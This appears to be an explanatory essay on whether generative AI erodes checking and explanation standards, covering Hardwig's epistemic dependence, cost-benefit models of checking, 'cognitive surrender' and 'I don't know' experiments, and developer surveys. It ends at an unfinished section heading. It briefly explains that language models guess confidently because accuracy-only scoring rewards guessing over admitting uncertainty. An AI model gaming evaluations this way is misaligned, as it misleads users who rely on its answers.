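# Does generative AI erode standards of checking and explanation in technical and legal work?

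## What are standards of checking, and what would count as their erosion?

Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images using patterns learned from large amounts of data. Engineers, programmers, scientists and lawyers use it to draft work that other people will rely on, such as calculations, programs, research papers and court filings. The output reads well and is often right. Critics argue that this does harm over time, because people who can easily get good answers stop testing them and asking why they are right. Defenders reply that people have always relied on tools and experts they could not check, and that a more reliable source needs less checking.

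The dispute is about epistemic standards, meaning the amount and kind of support that a person or community requires before accepting a claim. Checking, or verification, is one way to get that support. It means testing a claim against something other than its source, such as a document, a measurement or a rerun. A user can check a chatbot's claim by opening the document it cites, but not by asking the chatbot whether it is sure.

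### Knowledge on other people's word

Standards of checking were never as high as the phrase suggests. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig listed things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car needed its carburetor rebuilt. He thought such beliefs were rational. In his account, if A has evidence for a claim and B has none, but B has good reasons to think A has it, then B has good reasons to believe the claim. B's reasons show that A did the necessary inquiry, but they add nothing to the case for the claim itself. So a chain of people trusting one another has to end with someone who has the evidence.

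Experts also rely on work they have not checked. Hardwig observed that scientists do not repeat each other's experiments unless the experiment is important and something about it "seems fishy". His main example was a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent some 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 that mattered. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, perhaps without fully understanding it, or only the group knows it, and he left readers to choose between the two.

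Later philosophers have further separated knowing from checking. *Checking and the Argument from Inquiry* recounts Guido Melchior's view that knowing something does not require having checked it. Woodard, in *Why Double-Check?*, argues that a person can rationally double-check something they already know, for instance to become certain. Palmira, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check*, defends a duty to double-check when someone acquires higher-order evidence, or evidence about how reliably they formed a belief. News that a tool sometimes invents references would seem to be such evidence.

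On Hardwig's account, a chain of trust depends on somebody in it having examined the evidence, and that is hard to tell from a chatbot's answer. A chatbot's paragraph about a drug's side effects may restate a clinical trial or may have no basis. If a doctor passes it on under her own name, her colleagues will reasonably assume an inquiry that never took place. People can repair the chain by checking the source instead of every claim. Most people trust a thermometer because somebody tested thermometers of that kind, and a tested error rate could give them a similar basis for trusting an AI tool. But somebody has to do that testing in earnest. *Checking Again*, a paper on the philosophy of inquiry, distinguishes real checking, which is an attempt to collect information, from habits like jiggling a lock a few extra times. A reviewer's routine signature can be such a habit, so the number of signatures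 is a poor measure of how much checking goes on.

### The result, the reasoning and the explanation

Cancelling the two sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct even though the method is invalid. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* to illustrate a kind of accidental success they found in AI solutions to mathematics problems. The example also helps distinguish three things that people tend to confuse when they discuss "checking AI".

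Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct. Dividing 16 by 64 on a calculator confirms the result, but reading the working shows that the reasoning is wrong, because cancelling digits is not a legitimate step. Understanding differs from both kinds of checking and means knowing why a result holds well enough to say when it would fail. A person who understands fractions can predict that the same trick will turn 12/24 into 1/4, which is wrong. Whether anybody needs that understanding when the result works is a separate question from whether anybody checked.

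In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) compared the correctness of AI models' answers with the correctness of their reasoning. They collected 237 solutions by three leading models to hard physics questions and labelled each one for whether the final answer was right and where the first false step occurred. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 contained a mistake in the reasoning. Eight of these mistakes were in a side exploration or were corrected later in the solution, seven were in supplementary claims, and seven were slips that did not affect the answer. The argument for the correct answer failed in only two cases. In one, the question asked how a mute on a violin's bridge affects a resonance frequency, but the model argued from an amplitude, and both happen to go down.

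So for these questions, a correct answer was a good sign of an adequate argument. Mang and colleagues found a worse ratio, with GPT-5 using unsound steps to reach 4 of its 29 correct answers. But they had chosen the questions because a smaller model kept getting them right for bad reasons, so the rate should be lower in ordinary use.

The physics study also suggests that reasoning is harder to check than results. In a pilot, six people independently marked the same 18 solutions. Pairs of markers agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step went wrong first. When Yeadon and colleagues gave AI reviewers the correct answer, the reviewers caught many more of the solutions with wrong final answers, but they showed no sign of improvement on solutions that reached the correct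 answer despite a false step.

Professional work, however, seldom comes with a correct answer to check against. Someone reviewing a bridge calculation can often test the result only by going through the reasoning or redoing the calculation. Without a quicker check, reviewers may be tempted to judge the work by how it reads.

Psychologists make slightly different distinctions. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) separate verification from the motivation to learn how AI systems work and from reflection on the wider effects of using them. Learning how AI works is useful, but it is different from understanding an answer, since a person may know a lot about language models without knowing why a particular beam will hold.

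### Why the errors are hard to see

Checking a text by how well it reads works badly with generative AI because of how the software learns. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show mathematically that this training has uneven results even if the text contains no errors. The model learns spelling and grammar well because they follow patterns that recur constantly. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so the model cannot work it out if it is missing from the text, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. They prove that, in a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model at this stage will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

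A language model writes a wrong birthday in the same well-formed sentence as a right one, because it has mastered writing sentences that look competent. In human work, looking competent and being correct tend to go together, at least roughly. For example, a student who has not read the book usually writes a vague essay about it.

Further training removes many of these errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that too many remain because developers compare models mainly by the share of questions answered correctly. By that measure, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, so a guess can only help. When they asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, each confidently gave a different, specific, wrong answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that false answers are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain, even though no model will ever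 answer every question correctly.

An AI tool's stated confidence could help reviewers decide what to check, if it were reliable. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested AI tools on the kind of document work that financial firms do, and measured whether the confidence stated for each item separated right items from wrong ones. On summaries of real company filings it scored 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. It did better on a wider set of tasks, mostly on synthetic documents. When a tool stated no confidence, reviewers would have had to check all of its output, because they had no basis for skipping any of it. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share needing review fell to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 set-ups.

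### When a check pays

Halving the review is an improvement only if the unreviewed half was not worth reviewing. A simple rule covers this. Let p be the chance that an answer contains an error, d the chance that a check finds an error that is there, L the loss if the error gets through, and c the cost of the check. The check pays if

p × d × L > c

Strictly, L should leave out the work of repairing an error once it is found, since someone has to do that work either way. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) works out a fuller version in which the worker decides how many minutes to spend checking. In his example, it takes five minutes on average to find an error that is present, ten minutes to fix it, and ten hours to undo one that has escaped. Checking then takes more time than it saves, on average, once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error.

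Lijo also notes that when someone skips a check and an error gets through, somebody else often pays for it. Suppose an engineer uses AI to draft a calculation for a client. A check costs $200 and finds nine in ten errors, so d is 0.9. An error that gets through costs $10,000, of which the engineer pays $2,000 and others pay the rest.

| Chance of error | What a $200 check saves the engineer | What it saves everyone together | What happens |
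|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $360 | $1,800 | The engineer checks |
| 5% | $90 | $450 | The engineer skips a check that was worth making |
| 1% | $18 | $90 | Skipping is reasonable for everyone |

The engineer stops checking once the tool's error rate falls below about 11%, although checking is worthwhile down to about 2.2% if losses to other people are included. Between those rates, a well-informed engineer acting sensibly leaves other people exposed, and a better tool can move the engineer into that range. If the error rate falls from 20% to 5% and the engineer stops checking, the share of calculations that go out wrong rises from 2% to 5%. The total expected loss, including the cost of any checking, rises from $400 to $500 per calculation. The engineer is better off, but other people lose more than the engineer gains.

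The numbers in the rule are rarely known this well. The error rate has to be estimated, and Lijo calculates how much auditing it takes to justify giving up checks. To be 95% confident that the engineer's tool errs less than 2.2% of the time, someone would have to audit about 135 calculations and find no errors. Even then, occasional checks are useful. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a paper on AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, argues that as errors become rare, checking matters less for catching them and more for keeping the user's trust in line with the tool's actual performance.

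The chance that a check works is also uncertain, because the reference used for checking can be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 reference answers and judged 16 to be incorrect or physically defective. Ahuja found that correct answers from two models had been marked wrong because of an error in one of his own answer keys.

### What erosion would mean

Erosion can be defined as checking less than the whole loss justifies. A tool that reduces checking therefore doesn't necessarily erode standards. An engineer who skips the check at a 1% error rate has adapted to a better tool, but skipping it at 5% is erosion, even if the choice looks sensible to the engineer.

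Overrating the tool can lead to the same result. In Lijo's example, a worker who believes that errors are ten times rarer than they are can save about 12 minutes of measured time per task but lose about 33 minutes overall, once somebody has dealt with the extra errors. Publishing accurate error rates would help this worker, but not the engineer in the table, who already knows the error rate.

One might object that a profession lowers its standard whenever it accepts claims on thinner support, even if the trade-off is worthwhile. The objection has some force, particularly in research, where other people build on a mistake for years and nobody can predict the harm. But that is a reason to set L high. If a standard ignored the effort of checking, Hardwig's physicists and nearly everyone else would have failed to meet it long before generative AI existed. The definition does have a real limitation,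 which is that understanding counts only through the losses it would prevent, and some people will find that too little.

Erosion also implies a change. A field that has always checked too little has a low standard rather than an eroding one, so showing erosion requires a baseline from before the tools arrived and a trend since then. A fall in time spent checking is not enough. In Lijo's model, a worker who knows the true error rate and takes the full loss from errors into account checks less as the tool improves, yet the share of finished drafts that still contain an error barely changes. Once the tool is good enough to leave unchecked, that share falls with each further improvement. Less checking would therefore suggest erosion if more errors also got through and the work had not become harder in the meantime.

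Some errors in finished work are better evidence about standards of checking than others. Those that would have survived any reasonable check are little evidence of anyone's standards. A reference to a nonexistent paper is good evidence that nobody looked it up, because a lookup takes minutes and almost always exposes the error. If the lookup costs $5 and a false reference does $10,000 of damage, checking is worth the cost even when only one reference in 1,500 is false. A rising count of such errors may still reflect a rising number of documents, so the count should be reported alongside that number.

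The best evidence would come from the design Lijo recommends, in which people do the same kind of work with and without the tool, and auditors who do not know which is which count the errors left in the finished work. Measuring time saved cannot replace that count. Lijo imagines two analysts who each get an AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in 6 minutes, leaving both wrong figures in it.

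## Why might people check less when an AI answers, and do they?

As generative AI spreads, critics expect more people to work like the faster of Lijo's two analysts, who didn't check the draft. Some of their reasons are economic and others are psychological. Researchers have tested several of these reasons, mostly by giving people an AI tool that is sometimes wrong and recording what they do with its answers.

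### Reasons to expect less checking

Writing a plausible report used to take effort, and that effort was weak evidence that the writer had looked into the matter. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, argues that courts, banks and newsrooms came to depend on this kind of evidence, treating certain documents, voices and faces as proof because they were hard to fake. Generative AI has made them easy to produce, while checking them still takes about as much work as before. Ferrara is mainly concerned with fraud and propaganda, but honest work has the same problem. An analyst can now get ten drafts in the time it took to write one, but has no more time to check them.

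*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites research showing that people rely on an AI more when checking its output takes more effort. But AI can also make checking easier. In the experiments of *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers more efficiently, and no less accurately overall, when they saw relevant passages from the source or an AI-written explanation. On lists and summaries, which are harder to check, they were somewhat less accurate with these aids than with the full document. One possible reason is that people accept the easy answer when checking is hard.

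A second argument is that people mistake fluency for accuracy. Ghafouri (2025), in *The Variance Paradox*, argues that quick, polished answers save people effort, which makes them trust the answers more and so check them less. Human advisers often hesitate or admit that a question is outside their field, which prompts the listener to be careful. Chatbots do this less often. People may also trust a chatbot on one subject because it did well on another, an error that *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) calls the fallacy of composition. The inference is more reasonable with people, whose skills often depend on abilities that carry over between tasks.

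People deferred to machines before chatbots existed. Psychologists who studied pilots and cockpit automation described automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence. It leads to errors of omission, when someone misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, when someone follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in 2000 that people made fewer of these errors when they were accountable for accuracy, so the bias depends partly on circumstances.

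Attention may also flag when errors are rare. Someone who checks fifty answers and finds nothing wrong has some reason to skip the next check. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, models this idea mathematically. In the model, a recruiter has to accept or reject job candidates, and an AI tool gives each one a score. The recruiter can follow the score or examine the candidate, which always leads to the right decision but has a cost C, expressed as a fraction of the value of a right decision. The recruiter examines a candidate only when the score leaves enough doubt, meaning that the candidate's chance of being suitable lies between C and 1 − C. A more accurate tool gives more extreme scores, so fewer candidates fall in that range.

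The effect on errors is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose half the candidates are suitable and C is 0.1. Dell'Acqua's formulas then give these results:

| Accuracy of the tool alone | Candidates the recruiter examines | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 87.5% | 41% | 1.6% |
| 97% | 10% | 0.7% |

The recruiter makes a few more wrong decisions with the middle tool than with the worst one, but is acting sensibly, because the middle tool saves about half the effort. If those mistakes mostly hurt the employer or the candidates, the group as a whole can be worse off with the middle tool, as with the engineer who stopped checking at a 5% error rate. The best tool reduces errors again, so the problem in this model is with tools that are good but not very good.

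The last argument is about norms. Once some people in an office stop checking, those who still check look slow, because a checked draft and an unchecked one can look alike. The faster pace then becomes expected. Ghafouri similarly claims that individual acts of deference add up to a collective change, although his subject is the variety of ideas rather than checking. The argument about norms has the least evidence, because the main experiments tested people one at a time.

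### What people do with a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026) ran the best-known experiments on this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone uses a tool for a limited task, such as a calculator for a sum, and continues to reason about the rest.

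Their three studies included 1,372 people and 9,593 answers. The studies were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their predictions and methods before collecting data. Participants answered seven problems from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

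In the first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. People working alone got 45.8% of the problems right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

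Press reports often say that people accepted wrong answers about 80% of the time. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* gives the figure but not what it is a percentage of. The paper's figure is 79.8%, and it covers only the problems in the first study where the chatbot was set to be wrong and the participant chose to consult it. Participants consulted it on 52.8% of the problems where it was set to be wrong, so they accepted its wrong answer on about 42% of all such problems.

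The other common figure, 73.2%, is also the share of cases in which someone consulted the chatbot when its answer was wrong and followed it, but it pools all three studies and a small additional online sample. It includes people working under a time limit and people whom Shaw and Nave paid for correct answers. In the remaining cases, people rejected the chatbot's answer and either got the problem right (19.7%) or still got it wrong (7.1%).

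The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of how often the chatbot misled people than either of those two figures. Its wrong answers were the tempting ones, which many people would have given anyway, and people working alone got more than half the problems wrong. If the chatbot affected only those who consulted it, their accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points, which is a large effect but much smaller than "80%" suggests.

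Access to the chatbot raised participants' confidence whether or not its answers were right. Those with access rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those without, even though about half the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it weren't significantly less confident. In the third study, where participants rated each answer separately, their confidence was about the same on problems where the chatbot was right and where it was wrong. Still, the answers participants were more confident in were more likely to be correct.

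The second study tested time pressure on 485 people by giving some of them 30 seconds per problem. On a problem without AI, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under time pressure, people who consulted the chatbot at least twice got 71.3% right when it was correct and 12.1% when it was wrong. Correct advice therefore more than offset the effect of the time limit. Time pressure didn't clearly change how often people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong advice (72.3%, compared with 74.6% without a limit). But in the pooled analysis, people under time pressure were less likely to reject a wrong answer and then find the right one.

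Incentives and feedback had a stronger effect. In the third study, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave gave one group 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after each answer whether it was right. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers it received from the chatbot, while the control group rejected 20.0%.

| Accuracy in the third study | No AI | AI set to be right | AI set to be wrong |
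|---|---|---|---|
| No incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Paying people and giving them feedback made them better at the problems with or without AI, but the paid group still did 18.7 points worse with a wrong chatbot than on a problem without AI. The study's design doesn't separate the effect of money from that of feedback. This matters for professional work because an employer can reward accuracy but usually can't tell an engineer, seconds after each calculation, whether it was right.

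Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. However, Shaw and Nave inferred surrender from participants' answers and didn't observe how participants reached them. A participant who worked through a problem, made the usual mistake and then found that the chatbot agreed would count as having surrendered.

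### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Someone who can't check an answer can still suspend judgment, or decline to answer because they don't know enough. Shaw and Nave didn't measure this, but Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) did in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that are hard to remember and rarely appear in writing, so that a language model would tend to make them up. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, answered wrongly almost every time. Participants could always decline to answer.

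Participants with AI chose whether to ask for its answer, except in Study 4, the last study, where the answer appeared automatically. Some participants in Studies 2 to 4 earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

| Study | People | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% |
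| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% |
| | | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% |
| | | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 853 | No | 35% | 1% |
| | | Yes | 39% | 7% |

The people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. With no money at stake, they were correct 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without AI. Some must have used the AI's answer instead of one they knew or could have guessed. In Study 2, average confidence was 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without it.

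When nothing was at stake, taking the AI's answer was reasonable enough, because a wrong answer was penalized no more than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues blame the same incentive for guessing by language models. In the Study 3 conditions with money, people without AI answered 27% of questions correctly and declined 41%, so they lost about half a cent per question under the payment rule. People with AI answered 16% correctly and declined 8%, so they lost about 6 cents per question. They could have avoided this loss by leaving the answers blank, which takes less effort than checking.

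Marcoccia and colleagues had preregistered a more specific prediction, that money would make people decline questions more often and that AI would weaken this effect. AI did not significantly weaken it in any of the three studies. In Study 3, money raised the share of declined questions by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 points with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The relative rise was larger with AI, from 2% to 8%. So the low rates with AI are not completely fixed, though they stay far below the rates without it.

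Money also made people more selective. In Study 3, they asked for the AI's answer on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. Without AI, money made no difference to accuracy in that study or the next. Marcoccia and colleagues take this as a sign that people can use their own judgment when they have a reason to. They didn't record whether anyone looked up the answers elsewhere, so their results concern whether people chose to answer rather than whether they checked.

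### An earlier experiment with recruiters

Dell'Acqua tested his model on professionals before chatbots became common. He hired 181 recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software job that required mathematics. The résumés came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so he could score each decision against actual test results. Some recruiters worked without AI, while others received recommendations from a tool that was about 75%, 85% or 99% accurate and knew roughly how accurate it was.

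Recruiters with the 75% tool spent more time on each résumé, followed the recommendation less automatically, and made better assessments than those with the 85% tool. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference. Many people have cited the experiment as evidence that better AI makes people careless. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* draws the milder lesson that designers should consider how users will behave as well as how accurate the tool is.

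Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, gives good reasons for caution. By his reading of the results, recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the 75% tool and 74.4% with the 85% tool, so the two groups with AI were almost equally accurate. The difference between them was clearer in a measure that also included the recruiters' confidence, but it was barely statistically significant. Dell'Acqua also described the two tools in different words, so it is hard to tell what the recruiters were reacting to. Collins expects the findings on time and effort to hold up better than the finding on accuracy.

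His other point is a stronger objection to the usual interpretation. A recruiter who followed every recommendation from the 85% tool would have been right about 85% of the time, but the recruiters who had that tool lost more than 10 points by overruling it. They may have paid less attention than their colleagues, but they would have done better in this task if they had accepted every recommendation without checking it.

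### What people say about their checking

These experiments show whether people accept wrong answers, but most of the evidence on how often people check in ordinary life comes from surveys. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. They asked an open question about whether people check AI results and received 890 usable answers. Of these, 75% described checking at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always check, while 24% said they check rarely or never. About a quarter said they compared the output with other sources.

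People who didn't check gave reasons that match the arguments above. Some trusted the tool or had found it usually right, and some thought the task wasn't important enough. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." People who did check often mentioned their own responsibility, a client, or the embarrassment of being wrong in front of others. One was following a company policy that required checking, so employers can apparently help keep norms from slipping.

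Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) report a higher figure in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*. In their online survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, 38% of those who used language models said they always verified the output, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. The researchers recruited people through their university, LinkedIn and e-mail, so the group may have been unusually careful. They also noticed that some respondents who said they always verified the output then admitted relying uncritically on AI summaries.

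Ryser and colleagues cite a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they had relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. This is compatible with the American result, even though it sounds more alarming, because someone who only sometimes checks AI output also relies on some of it unchecked.

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a 2025 survey of knowledge workers by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. The workers' effort also shifted from producing work to verifying the AI's output and fitting it into their own. So a person may think less about a task but spend a larger share of that thought on checking. According to Kelley and colleagues, the workers said they looked up sources, but also that lack of time limited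 how critically they could think. The survey can't show whether confidence in AI causes people to think less or whether people who think less are more confident in AI.

The reason people check may matter more than how often they do it. Among Kelley and colleagues' respondents, 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. This catches absurd answers, but a language model's mistakes usually look like its correct answers. People may also feel least able to check answers to complex problems, where checking is most needed. In the pilot study *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), 86.4% of participants thought they could verify an AI's answer to a simple problem, but only 59.1% thought so for a complex one. The study had only about 22 participants, and they rated their own ability.

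A few researchers have observed people checking AI answers. In *HANSEL* (2026), participants had to verify answers from an AI agent that searches the web. When the agent was wrong, they submitted the correct answer 60.7% of the time with an ordinary interface and 67.9% of the time with one that highlighted the evidence, though this difference could be due to chance. So people who know that their task is to check catch many errors, but far from all.

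Tools meant to help people judge an AI's answer can also reduce checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of showing how uncertain an AI's answer is, and logged when participants clicked on links to sources. Participants clicked less often with one of the displays than with no display. They may have felt they could judge the answer from the display alone. If the display is accurate, relying on it could be a sensible way to save effort, but it means fewer people look at the sources.

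### Is deferring to the AI rational?

The strongest objection to these experiments is that participants were right to defer. Chatbots are correct about most things, and participants had no reason to expect a trick. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and the one used by Marcoccia and colleagues was almost always wrong. A current model in ordinary use would do much better on many kinds of question. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best policy where a system is statistically superior.

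Their own numbers support the reply more than the press coverage suggests. In the first study, people with the chatbot got about 51% of the problems right across both kinds of problem, even though it was wrong half the time, while people without it got 45.8%. If people behaved the same way whatever the chatbot's error rate, it would have raised the average score as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time, and a chatbot that was right 95% of the time would have raised it to about 69%.

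More scepticism would not necessarily have helped them either. When people consulted the chatbot in the first study, they rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. Suppose they did the same with a tool that is wrong 5% of the time. In 1,000 consultations, they would reject about 10 of its 50 wrong answers and about 69 of its 950 right ones. Since each problem has only one correct answer, nearly all of those 69 rejections would be mistakes. On these figures, rejecting answers does more harm than good when the tool is wrong less than about 27% of the time. Collins's point about the recruiters applies here too. People lacked a good way to tell right answers from wrong ones, and general suspicion doesn't provide one.

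However, this reply only justifies deferring to a tool that is reliable on the question at hand, and people often don't know whether it is. Marcoccia and colleagues also put their questions to more advanced models, including GPT-5.5. These often got the other questions right, but all of them failed on the hardest one, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. A user who has seen such a model answer a hundred questions correctly has no obvious way to know that it will get this one wrong, so high average accuracy can encourage misplaced trust.

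An experiment with management consultants shows the same problem in a more realistic task. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) studied how AI affected the productivity and quality of the consultants' work. They designed one task to be hard for AI by combining a tricky statistical issue with misleading data. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, writes in Big Think that consultants solved it 84% of the time without AI but only 60 to 70% of the time with it. The experiment doesn't measure how common such tasks are, but it does show that trained professionals can fail to notice when AI is bad at the task they are doing.

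Users' confidence is also hard to explain as rational deference, because a sensible person might accept a chatbot's answer and still remember that it could be wrong. Rational deference also requires people to adjust to a tool's record. Shaw and Nave's paid participants learned after each problem whether their answer was right, so they had evidence that the chatbot was often wrong. They still followed 58% of its wrong answers, compared with 80% in the control group, so they adjusted only partly.

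The high error rates in these studies may hide part of the problem, because people have many chances to become suspicious of a chatbot that is wrong half the time. If attention drops when errors are rare, as Dell'Acqua's model implies, users of a better tool could miss a larger share of its errors than the 80% that participants missed here. They might still miss fewer errors in total, because the tool would make fewer. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

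These experiments are at best suggestive evidence of erosion, in the sense of people checking less than the total loss from an error would justify. A wrong answer could lose a participant only a few cents, and it harmed nobody else. Spending several minutes looking up a film to gain 20 cents would be a poor use of time. The experiments do make it more plausible that having an answer at hand changes how sure people feel, even when the answer is bad, which is one part of the argument.

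### Evidence over longer periods

Most of these results come from single-session studies. Shaw and Nave list this as a limitation, because people who use a chatbot every day might learn where it fails or come to trust it more. *Alignment Debt* (2025) notes that most research on trust and verification has concerned high-stakes fields such as medicine and law, and that the accumulated burden of routine checking has received less attention. The surveys don't show how checking changes over time either, since each covers one point in time and none has a baseline from before people had the tools.

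The closest thing to long-term evidence is about skill. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study of colonoscopy at several medical centres, which associated regular use of AI with worse performance when doctors later worked without it. The study was observational, so something else that changed over the same period may explain the decline. If AI did cause it, checking would probably suffer too, because doctors who are worse at finding growths unaided are also less able to notice when the AI misses one.

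Two of Kelley and colleagues' respondents describe how experience with AI could lead people to check its answers more often or less often. One now always checks, after receiving references that didn't exist. The other used to check, but has used AI for long enough to trust its answers.

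## Has checking declined in software, engineering and research?

Much of programmers' checking is recorded on the websites where they store code, which show who reviewed a change, what they wrote about it and when it went into the product. These records often go back to before the programmers used generative AI, so software is the best place to look for a long-term trend, which single-session experiments can't show. Other engineers seldom publish such records, so most of the evidence on engineering comes from software. In research, the best evidence of checking is in the references, because anyone can test later whether a cited paper exists.

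### How programmers checked code before AI

Before AI, a change to a program usually went through several checks. The author had to think it through and then ran tests, small programs that check whether the software does what it should. A second programmer then reviewed it. Most teams do this through a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the shared code, and the reviewer comments, asks for corrections or approves it. Many companies then release the change in stages, starting with a small share of users, so they can withdraw it if something breaks.

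*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) summarizes older research, which found that code review helped teams find bugs, spread knowledge of the code and teach it to newcomers. The research also found that reviewing is tiring and that reviewers' attention was scarce well before AI.

The effect of AI depends on how programmers use it. A programmer who accepts a suggested line still reads it while writing the next one, but one who asks a chatbot for a whole function may skip the thinking that writing it would have required. If the AI also writes the tests, they can repeat a misunderstanding in the code and still pass. A coding agent carries out an entire task and can submit the pull request, so the reviewer may be the first person to read the code. If an AI tool does the review, the code may have no human reader. Staged release still works in all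 these cases, but it catches only faults that show up quickly in use, and a fault is harder to trace when many more changes go out each day.

### What programmers say about checking

In October 2025, 1,149 developers rated their agreement with the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it" (saving the change to the project's history). Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) shows that 48% completely agreed, 27% somewhat agreed and only 14% disagreed. The widely quoted claim that only 48% of programmers verify AI code comes from a January 2026 press release by Sonar (2026), which sells tools for checking code, and it counts only those who completely agreed. The survey statement also leaves out later checks, such as a colleague's review.

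Sonar's other headline figure, that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI code to work correctly, has the same weakness. It counts everyone who didn't completely agree that they trust it, and a careful programmer might not completely agree about a colleague's code either. In the more useful answers about effort, 38% of respondents said reviewing AI code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's, while 27% said it takes less. And 61% agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable.

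Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked people in its *Developer Survey 2026* how far they trust AI output at work. Of the 14,304 who answered, 48% said they trust it when they can easily verify it, which was the most common answer. Only 6.6% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions. Stack Overflow reports that 87% now have some trust in AI output, up from 31% a year earlier, but more than half of that 87% trust it only when they can easily check it. Much of the increase may also come from the new wording, because the 2025 survey used a scale from high trust to high distrust.

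Programmers also seem to limit their use of AI in the riskiest work. In its blog post *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!*, Stack Overflow reports that people mainly use AI to write code in areas they know (67%) and to find bugs (61%), while only 20% use it to deploy, run or repair live systems. However, 58% of Sonar's respondents said their teams use AI in work on business-critical software. These findings are compatible because a team can use AI to write code for a payment system without using it to operate that system.

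Neither survey has a baseline for checking, since neither asked how often programmers checked their own code before they had AI.

### A company that doubled its output

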